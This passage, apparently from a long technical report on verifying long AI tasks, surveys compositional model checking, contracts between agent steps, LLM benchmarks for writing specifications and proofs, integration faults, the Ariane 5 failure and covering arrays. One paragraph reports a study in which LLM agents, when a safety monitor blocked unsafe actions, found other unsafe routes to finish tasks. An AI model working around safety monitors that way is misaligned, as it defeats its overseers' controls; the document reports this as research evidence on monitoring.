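If no smaller assumption works, the search ends at the weakest assumption, which may be huge. Only the actions that pass through the interface are visible from outside *M₁*. After a given sequence of actions, *M₁* might be in any of several internal states, and the assumption may have to keep track of which ones are possible. A part with 10 states has 1,024 sets of states, and a part with 20 has over a million. Nam and Alur (2006), in *Learning-based Symbolic Assume-guarantee Reasoning with Automatic Decomposition*, confirm that the weakest assumptions can be exponentially large in the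 size of the parts. Once *A* is as large as *M₂*, checking *M₁* with *A* is no easier than checking *M₁* with *M₂*, and learning *A* adds more work. The number of questions L* needs grows with about the square of the number of states in *A*.

An assumption can be smaller, and faster to check, when it refers to fewer kinds of message. In a small system with a server and two clients, Păsăreanu and colleagues learned an assumption with eight states when it could refer to all eight kinds of message, but one with three states when it could refer only to the four kinds that grant or cancel a reservation. Their tool can find such a subset by starting with few messages and adding others when a false alarm shows that they are needed. For a model of the Mars rovers' flight software with three users, the assumption for the full interface had reached 377 states when the run hit its limit of 30 minutes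 or one gigabyte of memory. With a narrower interface, the assumption needed eight states and the check took 12 seconds.

### How often splitting beats checking the whole

Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008), in *Breaking up is hard to do*, ran the broadest test. For a set of systems and requirements, they tried every way of dividing each system into two parts, using two verifiers, FLAVERS and LTSA. (A system of ten components can be split in two in 511 ways.) They generated the assumptions automatically. They then added more copies of repeated tasks to see whether splitting would still work on systems too large to check whole. It did in only a few cases, and then only for systems a few sizes larger, results they call discouraging.

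Because the study covered all two-way splits, a better way of choosing among them would not have changed the result. The study does not show whether using more than two parts, or assumptions written by people who understand the system, would work better.

Cobleigh also co-wrote the more hopeful *Learning to divide and conquer*, and its results are closer to his own study than its tone suggests. For the Mars rover model, the team checked that the rover never communicates and drives at the same time. This is how the two methods compared when they added users, with one learned assumption per split:

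| Users | States in the largest assumption | Time when split | Time for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1.6 s | 0.02 s |
| 3 | 8 | 4.8 s | 0.1 s |
| 4 | 10 | 13.7 s | 1.5 s |
| 5 | 12 | 35.2 s | 27.7 s |
| 6 | 14 | 91.8 s | out of memory |

Whole-system checking was faster up to five users and impossible at six, so splitting made it possible to check one more user. The assumptions stayed small, growing by two states per user, but the time for the split check nearly tripled with each user added. This was one of the better cases for splitting. On a model of a petrol station with five customers, the split check took 47 seconds and the whole-system check less than one. For one requirement on a graphical interface, the split check ran into its limits once the model had three or more "artists", the parts that the interface notifies of events, while the whole-system check took at most about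 1.5 seconds.

The times also leave out the work of finding a good order for the parts. The order matters, so the team generated every possible one beforehand. For larger systems this was sometimes impossible, so they reused the order that had worked for smaller versions.

### Choosing where to split

Nam and Alur had a program divide a system's variables into groups of similar size with as few connections between groups as possible. Their tool was clearly better than NuSMV, an established model checker, in 10 of 14 examples. In some of these it finished within seconds, while NuSMV had not finished after two hours. It was far worse in the other four. Two examples that took NuSMV a tenth of a second took Nam and Alur's tool over five minutes, because the learned assumptions had more than 100 states each. Four of the ten successes were artificial examples that Nam and Alur knew had small assumptions.

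They found no rule for choosing the number of parts. One of the artificial examples took 25 minutes with two parts and under a second with four. A robot example took under five minutes with two parts and didn't finish with three or four. Someone who doesn't know the right number in advance has to experiment, and the final running time doesn't include that time either.

Dardik, Porter and Kang (2024), in *Recomposition*, divide a system into as many components as they can and then recombine some of them. Their main example is the two-phase commit protocol, in which a manager asks several databases whether they can carry out a transaction and tells them all to commit only if every one of them can. With ten databases, the model checker TLC had not finished checking the whole protocol after an hour and 48 million states. With the protocol split into four components, the check took 92 seconds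 and at most about 261,000 states. Rejoining two of the four cut the time to 51 seconds. The finest division was therefore not the best one, which agrees with the voting formulas' results for steps of different sizes.

Their tool chooses a grouping automatically, based on how far each component is from the requirement. It starts with the components that directly affect the variables in the requirement, then adds those that affect the first group, and so on. It stops once the components checked so far are enough to rule out a violation. In the migration, a check that no customer pays twice would start with the invoices and subscriptions, and might not need to include the tax rates.

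The tool runs four strategies in parallel, one of which checks the whole system at once. When the tool and TLC each had four threads, the tool finished 32 benchmark problems and TLC finished 24. The tool was faster than TLC on 11, slower on 14 and equal on 8, and it did best on large problems and those that divide into at least four components. These results are better than those of Cobleigh and colleagues, but the two aren't directly comparable because the methods, benchmarks and baselines differ. Perhaps the most useful lesson for long AI tasks is to keep the whole-system check as one of the options, because nobody knew in advance which strategy would be fastest.

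### Lamport's objection

Others doubt that splitting by component is the right approach. In *Composition*, subtitled "A Way to Make Proofs Harder", Lamport (1997) wrote that once the mathematics is revealed, compositional reasoning "is seen to be of little use". He later called the approach "rather silly". His example is mutual exclusion, the requirement that two processes never use the same resource at once. Nobody designs a mutual exclusion algorithm one process at a time.

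*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows how to deduce the properties of a system from those of its components. An earlier paper of theirs, *Decomposing Specifications of Concurrent Systems*, describes the approach as "useful in substantial verification problems".

A proof about the whole system can still be divided in a different way, into one small proof for each possible action. The usual method is to find an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step, and then show that each action preserves it. These proofs aren't local checks in the sense used here, because whoever does one has to know the invariant, which describes the whole system. If the invariant has 40 clauses and the system has 40 actions, there are 1,600 combinations of clause and action, most of them trivial.

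Whether the objection applies to a long AI task depends on the requirement. The invoice conversion has a natural contract of its own, so checking it alone loses little. The requirement that no customer pays twice is closer to mutual exclusion, since it exists only because two parts can interfere. For requirements like that, writing a contract for each part may only divide the argument about the whole into pieces that are harder to follow.

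### Plans written during the run

All these methods start from an existing description of the system. If the plan is fixed, reviewers can check once how the contracts fit together and reuse the result on every run. *Agentproof* (2026) does something similar for AI agents. It extracts the graph of possible steps from four common agent frameworks and looks for dead ends, unreachable exits and violations of rules such as "a person must approve between these two actions". It checks graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, but it doesn't examine whether any step's output is true or sensible.

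*Lean4Agent* (2026) goes further and gives each step that a language model performs a Hoare-style contract, then proves that the contracts fit together. The proof assumes that whenever a step's precondition holds, the model can produce a result that satisfies the postcondition. For ordinary code, a proof can establish this once. A language model that is right 99% of the time still breaks its contract on some runs, so the output of every step has to be checked on every run. If all those checks pass, the proof shows that the whole is right, as far as the contracts describe it.

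Many agents, however, choose each action only after seeing the result of the last one. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, that checking before the run doesn't apply to such agents, which they take to be the majority of those in use. If the next step hasn't been chosen when the current one finishes, there is no assumption to compare the result with. The agent then has to write the contract during the run, or the current step has to produce a result general enough for whatever follows. Dantas and colleagues list contracts between segments of a plan as a direction for future research. Model checkers in the studies they reviewed had handled plans of only 5 to 30 actions, fewer than the billing migration has.

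The work of model checking a single agent grows at most polynomially with the size of the model, but checking several agents that run concurrently belongs to a class of problems that researchers believe to be much harder. Both studies of multi-agent systems in the survey modelled the group as a single machine that does one thing at a time. This avoids the difficulty but leaves out interference between parallel agents.

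The alternative is to check contracts while the agent works. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) monitors the sequence of tools that an agent calls. In its example, the contract assumes that a policy service provides valid authorisation data and requires the agent to issue refunds only within the authorised limit. A contract can also require that every request of a given kind eventually gets a response. A monitor can't establish that the agent has violated this requirement during a run, because the response may still come.

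A monitor of this kind follows whatever plan the agent makes up, and in one system in the survey, the work of checking each action doesn't depend on the length of the plan. But it has a weakness that a proof about the whole plan would not have. In one study that Dantas and colleagues describe, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions on customer-service-style tasks. In most settings, though, agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues rate this evidence as very weak because it comes from a single study in one domain.

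One partial remedy is to attach contracts to tools instead of steps. If the migration agent has 12 tools, somebody writes 12 contracts, and the agent can call the tools in any order as long as each call's precondition holds. The number of contracts then doesn't grow with the length of the task, though the number of precondition checks still does. Tool contracts are also less specific than step contracts. A contract for "write a file" can't include the requirement that every invoice appear exactly once, so the step still needs its own specification. The next section covers who writes that specification and how much work it takes.

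When steps run in sequence, the number of checks grows in proportion to the length of the task, but the total work of checking does so only if the contracts stay about the same size. If each contract has to mention every shared table, and a task twice as long has twice as many shared tables, the number of clauses to check quadruples. When parts run at the same time, splitting can make an otherwise impossible check feasible, but the work may still grow faster than linearly. In the Mars rover model, going from three users to six made the split check take 19 times as long.

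## Writing the specifications between parts

Someone has to write the contracts before 40 local checks can show that a migration is correct, and each check can catch only violations of its contract. The conversion step's contract covers the amounts and dates of invoices but not their currencies, so an agent that drops the currency from every invoice still passes the check.

A contract can also require too much. If every new invoice must have a tax number, and some old customers never had one, the reviewer will reject correct work. Somebody will notice this mistake because the step keeps failing. A contract that requires too little causes no failures, so nobody has a reason to look at it again.

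### The cost of proofs written by people

The classic example of software that people have verified by hand is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the program that controls what all other programs on a machine may do). A research team in Australia proved that its C code behaves as a formal specification requires. The proof took experts years and is many times longer than the code, although the kernel is far smaller than most commercial software.

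*Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (Matichuk et al., 2015) found that, in proofs from seL4 and other large projects, the length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement it proved.

If this relation holds generally, splitting a large statement saves a lot of work. Suppose the requirement on the whole migration has one clause per step, and proving a statement of *s* clauses takes *s*² units of work. Proving all 40 clauses together then takes 1,600 units, while proving them separately takes 40 in total.

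But contracts that fit together need more than one clause, because each must also state what the step needs from other steps and what they need from it. With two extra clauses each, the 40 contracts take 40 × 3² = 360 units of work. In general, *n* contracts of *c* clauses take *nc*² units, compared with *n*² for the whole, so splitting takes less work only if *c* is less than the square root of *n*. For 40 steps, the limit is about six clauses.

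The table compares one proof of the whole with two ways of splitting it. In the third column, every contract has three clauses. In the last column, each contract has one clause plus another for every ten steps in the task, as might happen if longer tasks had more shared tables.

| Steps | One proof of the whole | Three clauses per contract | Contracts that lengthen with the task |
|---|---|---|---|
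| 20 | 400 | 180 | 180 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 360 | 1,000 |
| 80 | 6,400 | 720 | 6,480 |
| 160 | 25,600 | 1,440 | 46,240 |

The work of the split proof grows linearly with the number of steps if the contracts stay the same length. If they lengthen, splitting saves work at 40 steps but takes more work than the single proof at 80. Joining the contracts adds to all the split figures, because somebody has to compare the 39 pairs of neighbouring steps and then show that the 40 contracts together give the company what it wanted.

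The quadratic relation may be weaker where automatic solvers do much of the proving. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) collects 849 functions from eight systems that experts had verified with Verus, a tool for Rust programs. In a logic library, a function has on average 29 lines of specification and 9 lines of proof. In a program for managing servers, the averages are 2,037 and 75, so the specification is about 70 times as long but the proof only about eight times as long. These figures don't refute the quadratic relation, because they are project averages and leave out the proofs of helper lemmas, the smaller statements that experts prove on the way to the main one.

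A reviewer's time would probably go to reading the specifications. An average task has 498 lines of specification and 54 lines of proof. A program can check the proof, but a person has to read the specification to know what the proof establishes. Functions in the same system presumably share many of those lines, so a reviewer has less to read per function as they get to know the system.

### Bugs in verified systems

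In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested systems that run across several machines and have machine-checked proofs. They still found serious bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly at the points where verified code meets unverified code. The billing migration has such a point wherever a step relies on the bank's server or on an old database that nobody has specified. A contract can include an assumption about the bank, but checking the migration's own steps will not test that assumption.

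AI agents have made proofs much cheaper, but such surprises still occur. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes an agent that wrote 77,700 lines of security software, including encryption and code for secure web connections, under the supervision of people who wrote none of the code. An automatic prover established 49,280 separate statements about the software. Supervising the agent cost 20 to 40 times less than verifying the code by hand, but the proofs missed several critical defects. A prover checks code only against the statements it is given, so it can miss a defect that none of them rules out.

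### Asking models to restore missing contracts

Writing contracts that fit together is a different skill from proving that code meets them. In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) set out to test the first skill with DafnyCOMP, 300 programs in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks each function against its contract. Each program is a chain of two to five functions, with the output of one passed to the next. The researchers say they removed the contracts and asked 13 models to write replacements. They report that after eight tries, 3.69% of programs passed the verifier on average, and 7% did for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

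The paper's headline "92% gap" is the difference between the share of answers that were valid Dafny code (95.67%) and the share that passed verification (3.69%), both on chains of functions. It does not measure the drop in going from single functions to chains. On two older benchmarks of single functions, 58% and 68% of answers passed verification, so that drop is 55 to 64 percentage points.

Part of that drop comes from the compounding of errors described earlier. The programs have 3.2 functions on average, and Xu and colleagues report a success rate of about 53% on single functions. If functions succeeded or failed independently, a model would get about 13% of whole programs right. The reported rate is much lower, but Xu and colleagues also chose their functions from the most complex 30% or so of the source collection. A fair comparison would use the same functions checked one at a time.

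The preprint has two further problems. Its table of results gives each model's rate after eight tries, and these 13 rates average about 1.3%, not 3.69%. The models' task is also unclear. In the prompt that Xu and colleagues print, the programs already have their preconditions and postconditions, and the models may not change them. Only the proof hints are missing, such as loop invariants, which are conditions that stay true through every round of a loop. If the prompt is accurate, DafnyCOMP mainly tests proving, but if the description in the text is accurate, the models had misleading instructions.

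The version published at the ICLR conference (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) expanded the collection to 400 programs, 100 of which have branching connections. In that version, the best model verified only 2% of the chains after eight tries, and most models verified less than 1%.

#### Three types of failure

In the preprint, Xu and colleagues sorted 900 failures with an automated analysis and checked a tenth of them by hand:

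- **Specification fragility (39%).** A contract is good enough for its own function but not for the next one. In their example, a function adds up the digits of a number. The result can't be negative, but the model left this out of the contract. The next function requires an input that isn't negative, so the verifier rejects the program although both functions are correct.
- **Implementation–proof misalignment (22%).** The annotations contradict the code or each other. One model asserted, in otherwise reasonable code, that zero is at least one.
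- **Reasoning instability (14%).** The model fails to carry an argument through repetition. For example, it writes a loop invariant that stops being true after a round of the loop, or gives no reason why a function that calls itself will ever stop.

The remaining 25% were syntax errors, timeouts and other problems. Specification fragility occurs only in the connections between functions, while the other two types, which make up 36% of the failures, can also occur inside a single function.

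#### Attempts without feedback

The models got eight separate attempts at each program, with no error messages from the verifier in between. The way the benchmark was built shows that this feedback matters a lot. Xu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 translate 1,200 Python programs into Dafny piece by piece, with up to ten rounds of correction based on the verifier's messages. It succeeded on 564, or 47%, and the 300 test programs come from these.

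Claude Sonnet 4 had therefore already produced a verified version of every program in the test. When it took the test without feedback, it verified 3.33% of the programs after eight tries. The tasks differ because during the translation it could choose code and contracts to suit each other. But the result is hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the failure points to a limit in how these models are built.

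How the functions connected made a large difference even with feedback. In early trials, the success rate for building programs fell from 47% for chains to less than 8% when functions could call each other in arbitrary patterns. Xu and colleagues suggest that the demands on specifications grow with the square of the number of functions. But they give only one success rate, covering programs of all lengths, so their data can't confirm this.

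### Proving against contracts that already exist

When people supply the contracts, models do much better. In *DafnyPro* (2026), the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 86% on DafnyBench, a set of 782 mostly short programs with specifications provided. The best score in the original DafnyBench study was about 68%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a later test in which the strongest single model reached about 89% and the models together solved about 96%.

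The functions in VeruSAGE-Bench come from real systems, and each task includes the full specification of the function and of everything it depends on. The verifier assumes all the other functions are correct, so the model only has to write one proof, which is checked locally against the given specifications. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model of November 2025, solved 797 of 849 tasks (94%), taking about 15 minutes and costing about $14 per task. It did equally well on an operating system whose code wasn't public when the model was trained, so memorization is an unlikely explanation.

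A failed proof is also easier to deal with than a wrong answer, because the verifier reports it. The 52 tasks that Opus 4.5 couldn't prove would go to a human expert. If the failure rate stays the same, the number of tasks sent to experts grows in proportion to the number of functions.

People had also done some of the dividing, since the original experts had used helper lemmas for 460 of the tasks. Opus 4.5 proved 92% of these tasks when the file included the lemma statements and 87% when it didn't. On the server-management program, the hardest in the collection, it proved 41% without the lemmas, at an average cost of $96 per task. Choosing a useful lemma is a kind of specification writing, since it means deciding which smaller statements would make the large one easy to prove.

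#### Whole repositories

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 complete software repositories in Lean, a language for writing programs together with their proofs. People had checked the 2,705 specifications in advance, about 63 per repository. In the main version of the test, the agent writes both the code and the proofs, and solves a repository only if it proves every specification.

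The best agent solved 27 of the 43 repositories. Ten were not solved by any agent, either in this version or in one where the code was given. The unsolved repositories had many specifications that concern several modules at once, such as invariants across modules or the consistency of a protocol. Agents tried to prove these one at a time and didn't build reusable lemmas.

Being free to write the code helped agents on easier repositories, where they could replace a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler one. On harder repositories, rewriting a function often broke proofs elsewhere. Success on single functions in VeruSAGE-Bench therefore doesn't carry over to a whole system, even with every contract in place.

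Vero also tests how well people check specifications. An agent could submit a formal proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong. While the benchmark was being built, these proofs uncovered several errors that human reviewers had missed. Such proofs can't reveal a specification that is consistent but describes the wrong behavior.

### Deriving contracts from the rest of the system

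If models write both the code and the contracts, they may make the same mistake in both. *FM-Agent* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives an example from a C compiler that Anthropic built with its coding agent. One function decides whether a word is a C keyword. To save time, it first rejects any word that doesn't begin with one of 16 letters and symbols, but the list omits "n", so the function wrongly rejects the keyword "nullptr". When a model derived the contract from the function's code, it repeated the error in the contract, so the code satisfied the contract despite the bug.

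FM-Agent avoids this by working from the top of the program down. A language model looks at each function, sees how its callers use its result, and writes down what they expect. The contract for the keyword function then required it to recognise all the keywords in the C standards, and the check found the bug.

If a function has several callers, its contract has to accept every input any of them might send and guarantee everything each of them relies on. The work of writing contracts therefore grows with the number of calls between functions as well as the number of functions, and functions with many callers get the longest contracts.

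FM-Agent uses contracts written in ordinary language. A language model checks each function against its contract, assuming that any other functions that function calls meet their own contracts. FM-Agent then tries up to ten times to write a test that triggers each suspected bug, and reports only the bugs it can trigger. In systems of up to 143,000 lines, it found 522 new bugs in code that the developers had already tested, taking at most two days per system.

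These results don't show how many bugs the method missed. Ding and colleagues found that Claude Code correctly predicted the output of small functions in 438 of 444 cases. The test provides a second check on wrong predictions that raise false alarms, but not on those that hide bugs. A function and the code that calls it can also contain the same mistake. If the same model wrote the whole billing system and treated amounts in cents as euros throughout, the contracts derived from the callers would repeat that mistake. FM-Agent partly guards against this by also using written standards and documents about the system.

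#### Contracts from one requirement on the whole

*CONVER* (Pirzada, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single requirement on a whole C program. A language model proposes a contract for each function, and a model checker then runs two checks. The first replaces every function with its contract and tests whether the requirement still holds. If this check fails, the contracts are usually too weak, and the language model strengthens them. The second tests each function's real code against its contract, and a failure usually means the contract is too strong.

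A contract that passes both checks is strong enough for the rest of the program and weak enough for its own function to meet. The checks would therefore catch the weak-contract error at the start of this section, if the requirement on the whole program mentions currencies.

ConVer verified 37 to 43 of 45 short programs, depending on the language model, and usually on the first attempt. Most of these programs were under 100 lines. It verified two or three of six programs that parse security certificates. Of 24 programs of about 2,000 to 4,300 lines, the model checker alone verified 10 within ten minutes each. With contracts from the three language models, it verified 11, 12 and 15. The checker was the same each time, so Pirzada and colleagues conclude that the quality of the contracts is what limits the method.

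#### Contracts in ordinary language

Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, tested more directly whether splitting helps a model find bugs. Their system, NLForge, starts with the functions that call no others and writes a structured summary of each one, including what callers must guarantee. When it reaches a function that calls others, it uses their summaries in place of their code. Li and Song compared this with giving the model the whole program at once to find memory errors, such as reading past the end of a stored list.

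The table adds up the results of three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a compressed version of Qwen3.5:

| Kind of program | Missed bugs, whole program | Missed bugs, split | False alarms, whole program | False alarms, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic tests | 48 | 56 | 523 | 416 |
| Data structures | 169 | 128 | 328 | 522 |
| Control flow | 84 | 32 | 12 | 10 |
| Total | 301 | 216 | 863 | 948 |

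One sentence in the paper defines the labels the other way round, but its scoring rule and discussion fit only this reading.

Splitting worked best on the control-flow programs, many of which come from real software. It cut missed bugs there by more than half without adding false alarms. On data structures, it missed about a quarter fewer bugs but raised 59% more false alarms, and Gemini missed 65 bugs with splitting, up from 26 without it. As Li and Song point out, a mistake in a summary can spread to the functions that rely on it. A model that reads the whole program may overlook something, but it avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on its own summaries.

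### Whether proving has moved ahead of specifying

Models have quickly improved at proving code against given contracts. On VeruSAGE-Bench, o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, proved 17% of the tasks with a generic coding agent, and Opus 4.5, released seven months later, proved 94%. There is no similar series of results for writing contracts. DafnyCOMP tested 2025 models without feedback and may not have tested contract writing at all, and FM-Agent and ConVer each used their own programs. Contract writing has probably improved more slowly than proving, but these figures don't show how much more slowly. A test that gave current models the chains from DafnyCOMP, without contracts but with the verifier's messages, would be much more informative.

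Writing specifications may also lag behind writing proofs. An agent that writes a proof can run the verifier and keep trying until the proof passes. With a method like ConVer's, it can also find out whether a contract fits the rest of the system. But no comparable check shows whether the requirement on the whole system is what people wanted. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *VeriEquivBench*, calling the evaluation of specification quality the bottleneck for verified code.

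How the work grows therefore depends on who writes the contracts. If a model writes them and a program can check them in both directions, as in ConVer, people write only the requirements on the whole system, so their work grows with the number of requirements, not steps. Few steps outside programming allow such checks. If a person must write or read every contract, the time is proportional to the number of steps if the contracts stay the same length. If they lengthen in proportion to the task, the time grows with the square of the number of steps, and the effort needed for the proofs may grow even faster.

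## Faults that appear when parts are combined

An **integration error** is a fault that appears only when someone combines parts that have passed their own checks. Comparing two steps' contracts can reveal such an error only if the contracts mention the detail that conflicts. If neither contract mentions the format of invoice numbers, the steps can use different formats and both still pass. Proofs don't rule out integration errors, and Fonseca and colleagues found bugs where verified code meets unverified code. The usual way to find these errors is to run the parts together, so the amount of work depends on how many combinations have to run.

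### Testing at three scales

Software engineers classify tests by how much of a system they run. A unit test runs one part alone. An integration test runs two or more parts together and checks what passes between them. An end-to-end test runs the whole system on realistic input, like the trial billing run at the end of the migration.

To unit-test one part, engineers usually replace the missing parts with stand-ins, small programs or files that supply what those parts should supply. Suppose the old billing system uses six-digit invoice numbers, and the conversion step pads them with zeros to eight digits, which its specification allows. A later step looks up each payment's invoice by number. The reviewer tests that step with a handmade file of six-digit numbers, because the old system uses that format. Both steps pass their tests, but in the real migration the lookup fails for every payment.

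The fault was in the stand-in, which was based on the reviewer's wrong belief about the conversion step. A more careful unit test of the payment step wouldn't have helped unless somebody had corrected that belief. An integration test with both real steps would have failed on the first payment, even if nobody had thought about number formats.

A failed integration test is harder to interpret, though, because it doesn't show which part is wrong. If all 40 steps of the migration run together for the first time and the result is wrong, any of the 780 pairs could be responsible. Adding the steps one at a time narrows the search to the newest step and its connections. But starting from the beginning each time takes 819 single-step runs for a 40-step task and 3,239 for an 80-step task. Saving the results of earlier steps avoids most of these runs, provided the new step doesn't change anything the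 earlier ones rely on.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket flew normally for about 37 seconds, then veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, a component that had worked on the earlier Ariane 4. It measures the rocket's movements and sends them to the main computer, which steers the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two identical units, one active and one as a backup. The failure happened in four stages:

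1. Each unit ran an alignment routine that was useful only before lift-off. On Ariane 4, the routine continued for about 40 seconds of flight, so that the launch team could resume a late-interrupted countdown without repeating an alignment of 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 had no use for this feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.
2. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4. A value related to this speed became too large for the 16-bit integer into which the routine converted it, and the conversion caused a software error.
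3. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup unit stopped first, and the active one stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason.
4. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. It swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke up under the aerodynamic forces.

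The unit met its specification, but the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of that specification. Engineers had looked for conversions that could fail in this way and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the load on the computer, reasoning that these three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. For the variable whose conversion failed, this was true on Ariane 4's trajectory, but Ariane 5's engineers reused the software on a trajectory where it was not.

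The backup unit was useless because it failed in the same way as the primary, just as voting fails when all attempts make the same mistake. An identical spare protects against random hardware faults, which rarely affect both units at once. According to the Inquiry Board, the Ariane programme had designed its error handling only for such faults.

#### Why the tests missed it

The project tested the flight control system at four levels, from single pieces of equipment up to the whole system. Each level was supposed to check what the previous one could not. Equipment tests subjected the inertial unit to harsher environmental conditions than Ariane 5 would produce, but never to Ariane 5's trajectory. Simulations of a complete flight included the trajectory, but for these the engineers replaced both inertial units with software models and used the real units only in electrical and low-level communication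 tests.

The engineers originally planned to include the real units in the flight simulations but dropped the idea in 1992. They argued that the units had already passed their own tests, that the simulated signals would not be precise enough, and that real equipment can't simulate its own failures. The simulation also ran in steps of six milliseconds, while the unit ran in steps of one. The Inquiry Board agreed that these arguments were technically valid but thought the engineers should have accepted less precision in order to test the real parts together.

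The supplier could have found the Ariane 5 fault without testing the whole rocket. The Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test of one unit, on a turntable with simulated acceleration signals from the planned trajectory, would have exposed it. So a local check would have been enough if its specification had included the trajectory, and someone who believes in decomposition can fairly call Ariane 5 a case of one badly specified interface.

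However, nobody knew that the specification lacked anything important. To notice the omission, an engineer would have had to connect the rocket's horizontal speed with a routine that served no purpose in flight. The project's reviews involved all the major partners and outside experts, and dealt with thousands of other problems. A flight simulation with the real units would have caught the fault without anyone suspecting it. That seems to me the main reason to run parts together even when each has passed a careful check.

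### How often interfaces are at fault

*Software Errors and Complexity* (Basili and Perricone, 1982) studied a program of about 90,000 lines for planning satellite missions. Over 33 months, programmers reported 215 errors in its 370 modules. Interface errors were the largest of five classes, at 39%, followed by errors in computation (19%), control flow (16%), data (14%) and initialization (11%). An interface error was a mistake in how a module used something outside itself, such as an incorrect call to another module or a wrong declaration of shared data.

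Dewayne Perry and Michael Evangelist found a much higher share in a large real-time system, which Perry and Stieg (1992) give as 68% of faults in *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*. Perry and Evangelist described the work in progress in 1985 and completed it in an update to *An Empirical Study of Software Interface Faults*. The studies defined interface faults differently, so the larger share in the larger system doesn't show that these faults become more common with size. Perry and Stieg remark that some earlier researchers had taken a narrow view of interface faults.

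Neither percentage is the share of integration errors in the sense used here. Calling a module with the wrong number of inputs is an interface error, but a local check against that module's contract can find it, and many modern compilers do this automatically. Basili and Perricone found that programmers could fix 89% of errors by changing a single module, and took this as a sign that the modules depended little on each other. That may be too optimistic, since Ariane 5's fault could also be fixed inside one component, but finding it required knowledge of the whole rocket.

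Separately developed systems can also fail when combined. *Fail through the Cracks* (Tang et al., 2023) studied failures between cloud systems that run side by side. These failures are caused by a discrepancy between two systems, which may not look like a bug in either. Agents that work with other companies' software face the same problem, often without access to its code.

#### Faults that take longer to fix

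Perry and Stieg asked developers of a system of over a million lines of code about faults found in testing. About two thirds of the questionnaires came back, and nobody could check the answers. Developers classified design and coding faults into 22 types. The most common was inadequate or changed functionality within a module, at 25%. Complex interfaces accounted for 11.4%, unexpected dependencies for 8%, poor coordination of changes for 4.9%, and dependencies on work in progress for other releases for 4.4%.

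Developers could reproduce 78% of unexpected dependencies at will, but 38% took more than five days to fix. Only 4% of errors in low-level logic, such as a loop that ends too early, took that long. Race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two concurrent parts acts first, were also hard to find, and developers could reproduce only 12% of them at will.

Testing also created problems. In the first part of the survey, 19.1% of all reported problems concerned the test environment and another 5.7% the tests, while 28.8% concerned design and coding. A test environment that imitates a large system is also a large system, and engineers have to update it as the real one changes. If a company tests its billing migration on a copy of the bank's server, it has to keep the copy accurate, or the end-to-end test will have the same weakness as the handmade invoice file.

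#### Smaller parts have more errors per line

Basili and Perricone expected larger modules to be more error-prone, and found the opposite:

| Executable lines in the module | Errors per 1,000 executable lines |
|---|---|
| 50 or fewer | 16.0 |
| 51–100 | 12.6 |
| 101–150 | 12.4 |
| 151–200 | 7.6 |
| More than 200 | 6.4 |

They think the most plausible explanation is that interface errors occur about equally often in every module, whatever its length, so short modules have more of them per line. But they also suggest that programmers may have written large modules more carefully, or that large modules still contained errors that testing had not reached.

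If their preferred explanation is right, splitting the billing migration into 80 steps instead of 40 would add faults as well as interfaces. Like the model-checking results of Dardik and colleagues, that would be a reason not to split a task as finely as possible.

Roughly half the modules with errors were adapted from earlier projects, and Basili and Perricone found that errors in these took more effort to correct than errors in new modules. Wrong or misunderstood requirements and specifications caused 28% of the errors in adapted modules, against 20% in new ones. The adapted algorithms were mostly sound, but their specifications weren't clear enough for use in slightly different circumstances, which is close to what happened on Ariane 5. An agent that reuses a conversion script from a previous customer's migration takes the same risk.

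### Testing many combinations at once

The migration's 40 steps form 780 pairs, 9,880 groups of three and 91,390 groups of four. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the groups of three by about eight and the groups of four by about seventeen. A reviewer who examined each group separately would soon have far too many to check.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests needed, because one test of the whole system exercises many combinations at once. Suppose a trial migration depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the customer is a company, whether the account is closed and whether the invoice is partly paid. Testing every combination would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tests. But if every failure depends on at most two conditions, the tests only need to cover all four combinations of answers for each pair of conditions. A list of tests that does this is called a covering array,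 and for ten conditions it needs only six tests.

The construction is simple:

1. In the first test, turn every switch off.
2. In the other five tests, turn each switch on exactly three times, choosing a different set of three tests for each switch. There are ten ways to choose three tests out of five, one for each switch.

The first test covers every pair with both switches off. Any two switches are on together at least once, because each is on in three of the five available tests. No two switches have the same set of three tests, so each is also on in some test where the other is off.

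With ten tests, each switch can be on in five of the last nine, and there are 126 ways to choose five out of nine. Ten tests therefore cover all pairs of 126 switches, which have about 8.5 × 10³⁷ possible settings. The general pattern is that two extra tests nearly quadruple the number of switches:

| Tests | Switches whose pairs they can cover |
|---|---|
| 6 | 10 |
| 8 | 35 |
| 10 | 126 |
| 12 | 462 |
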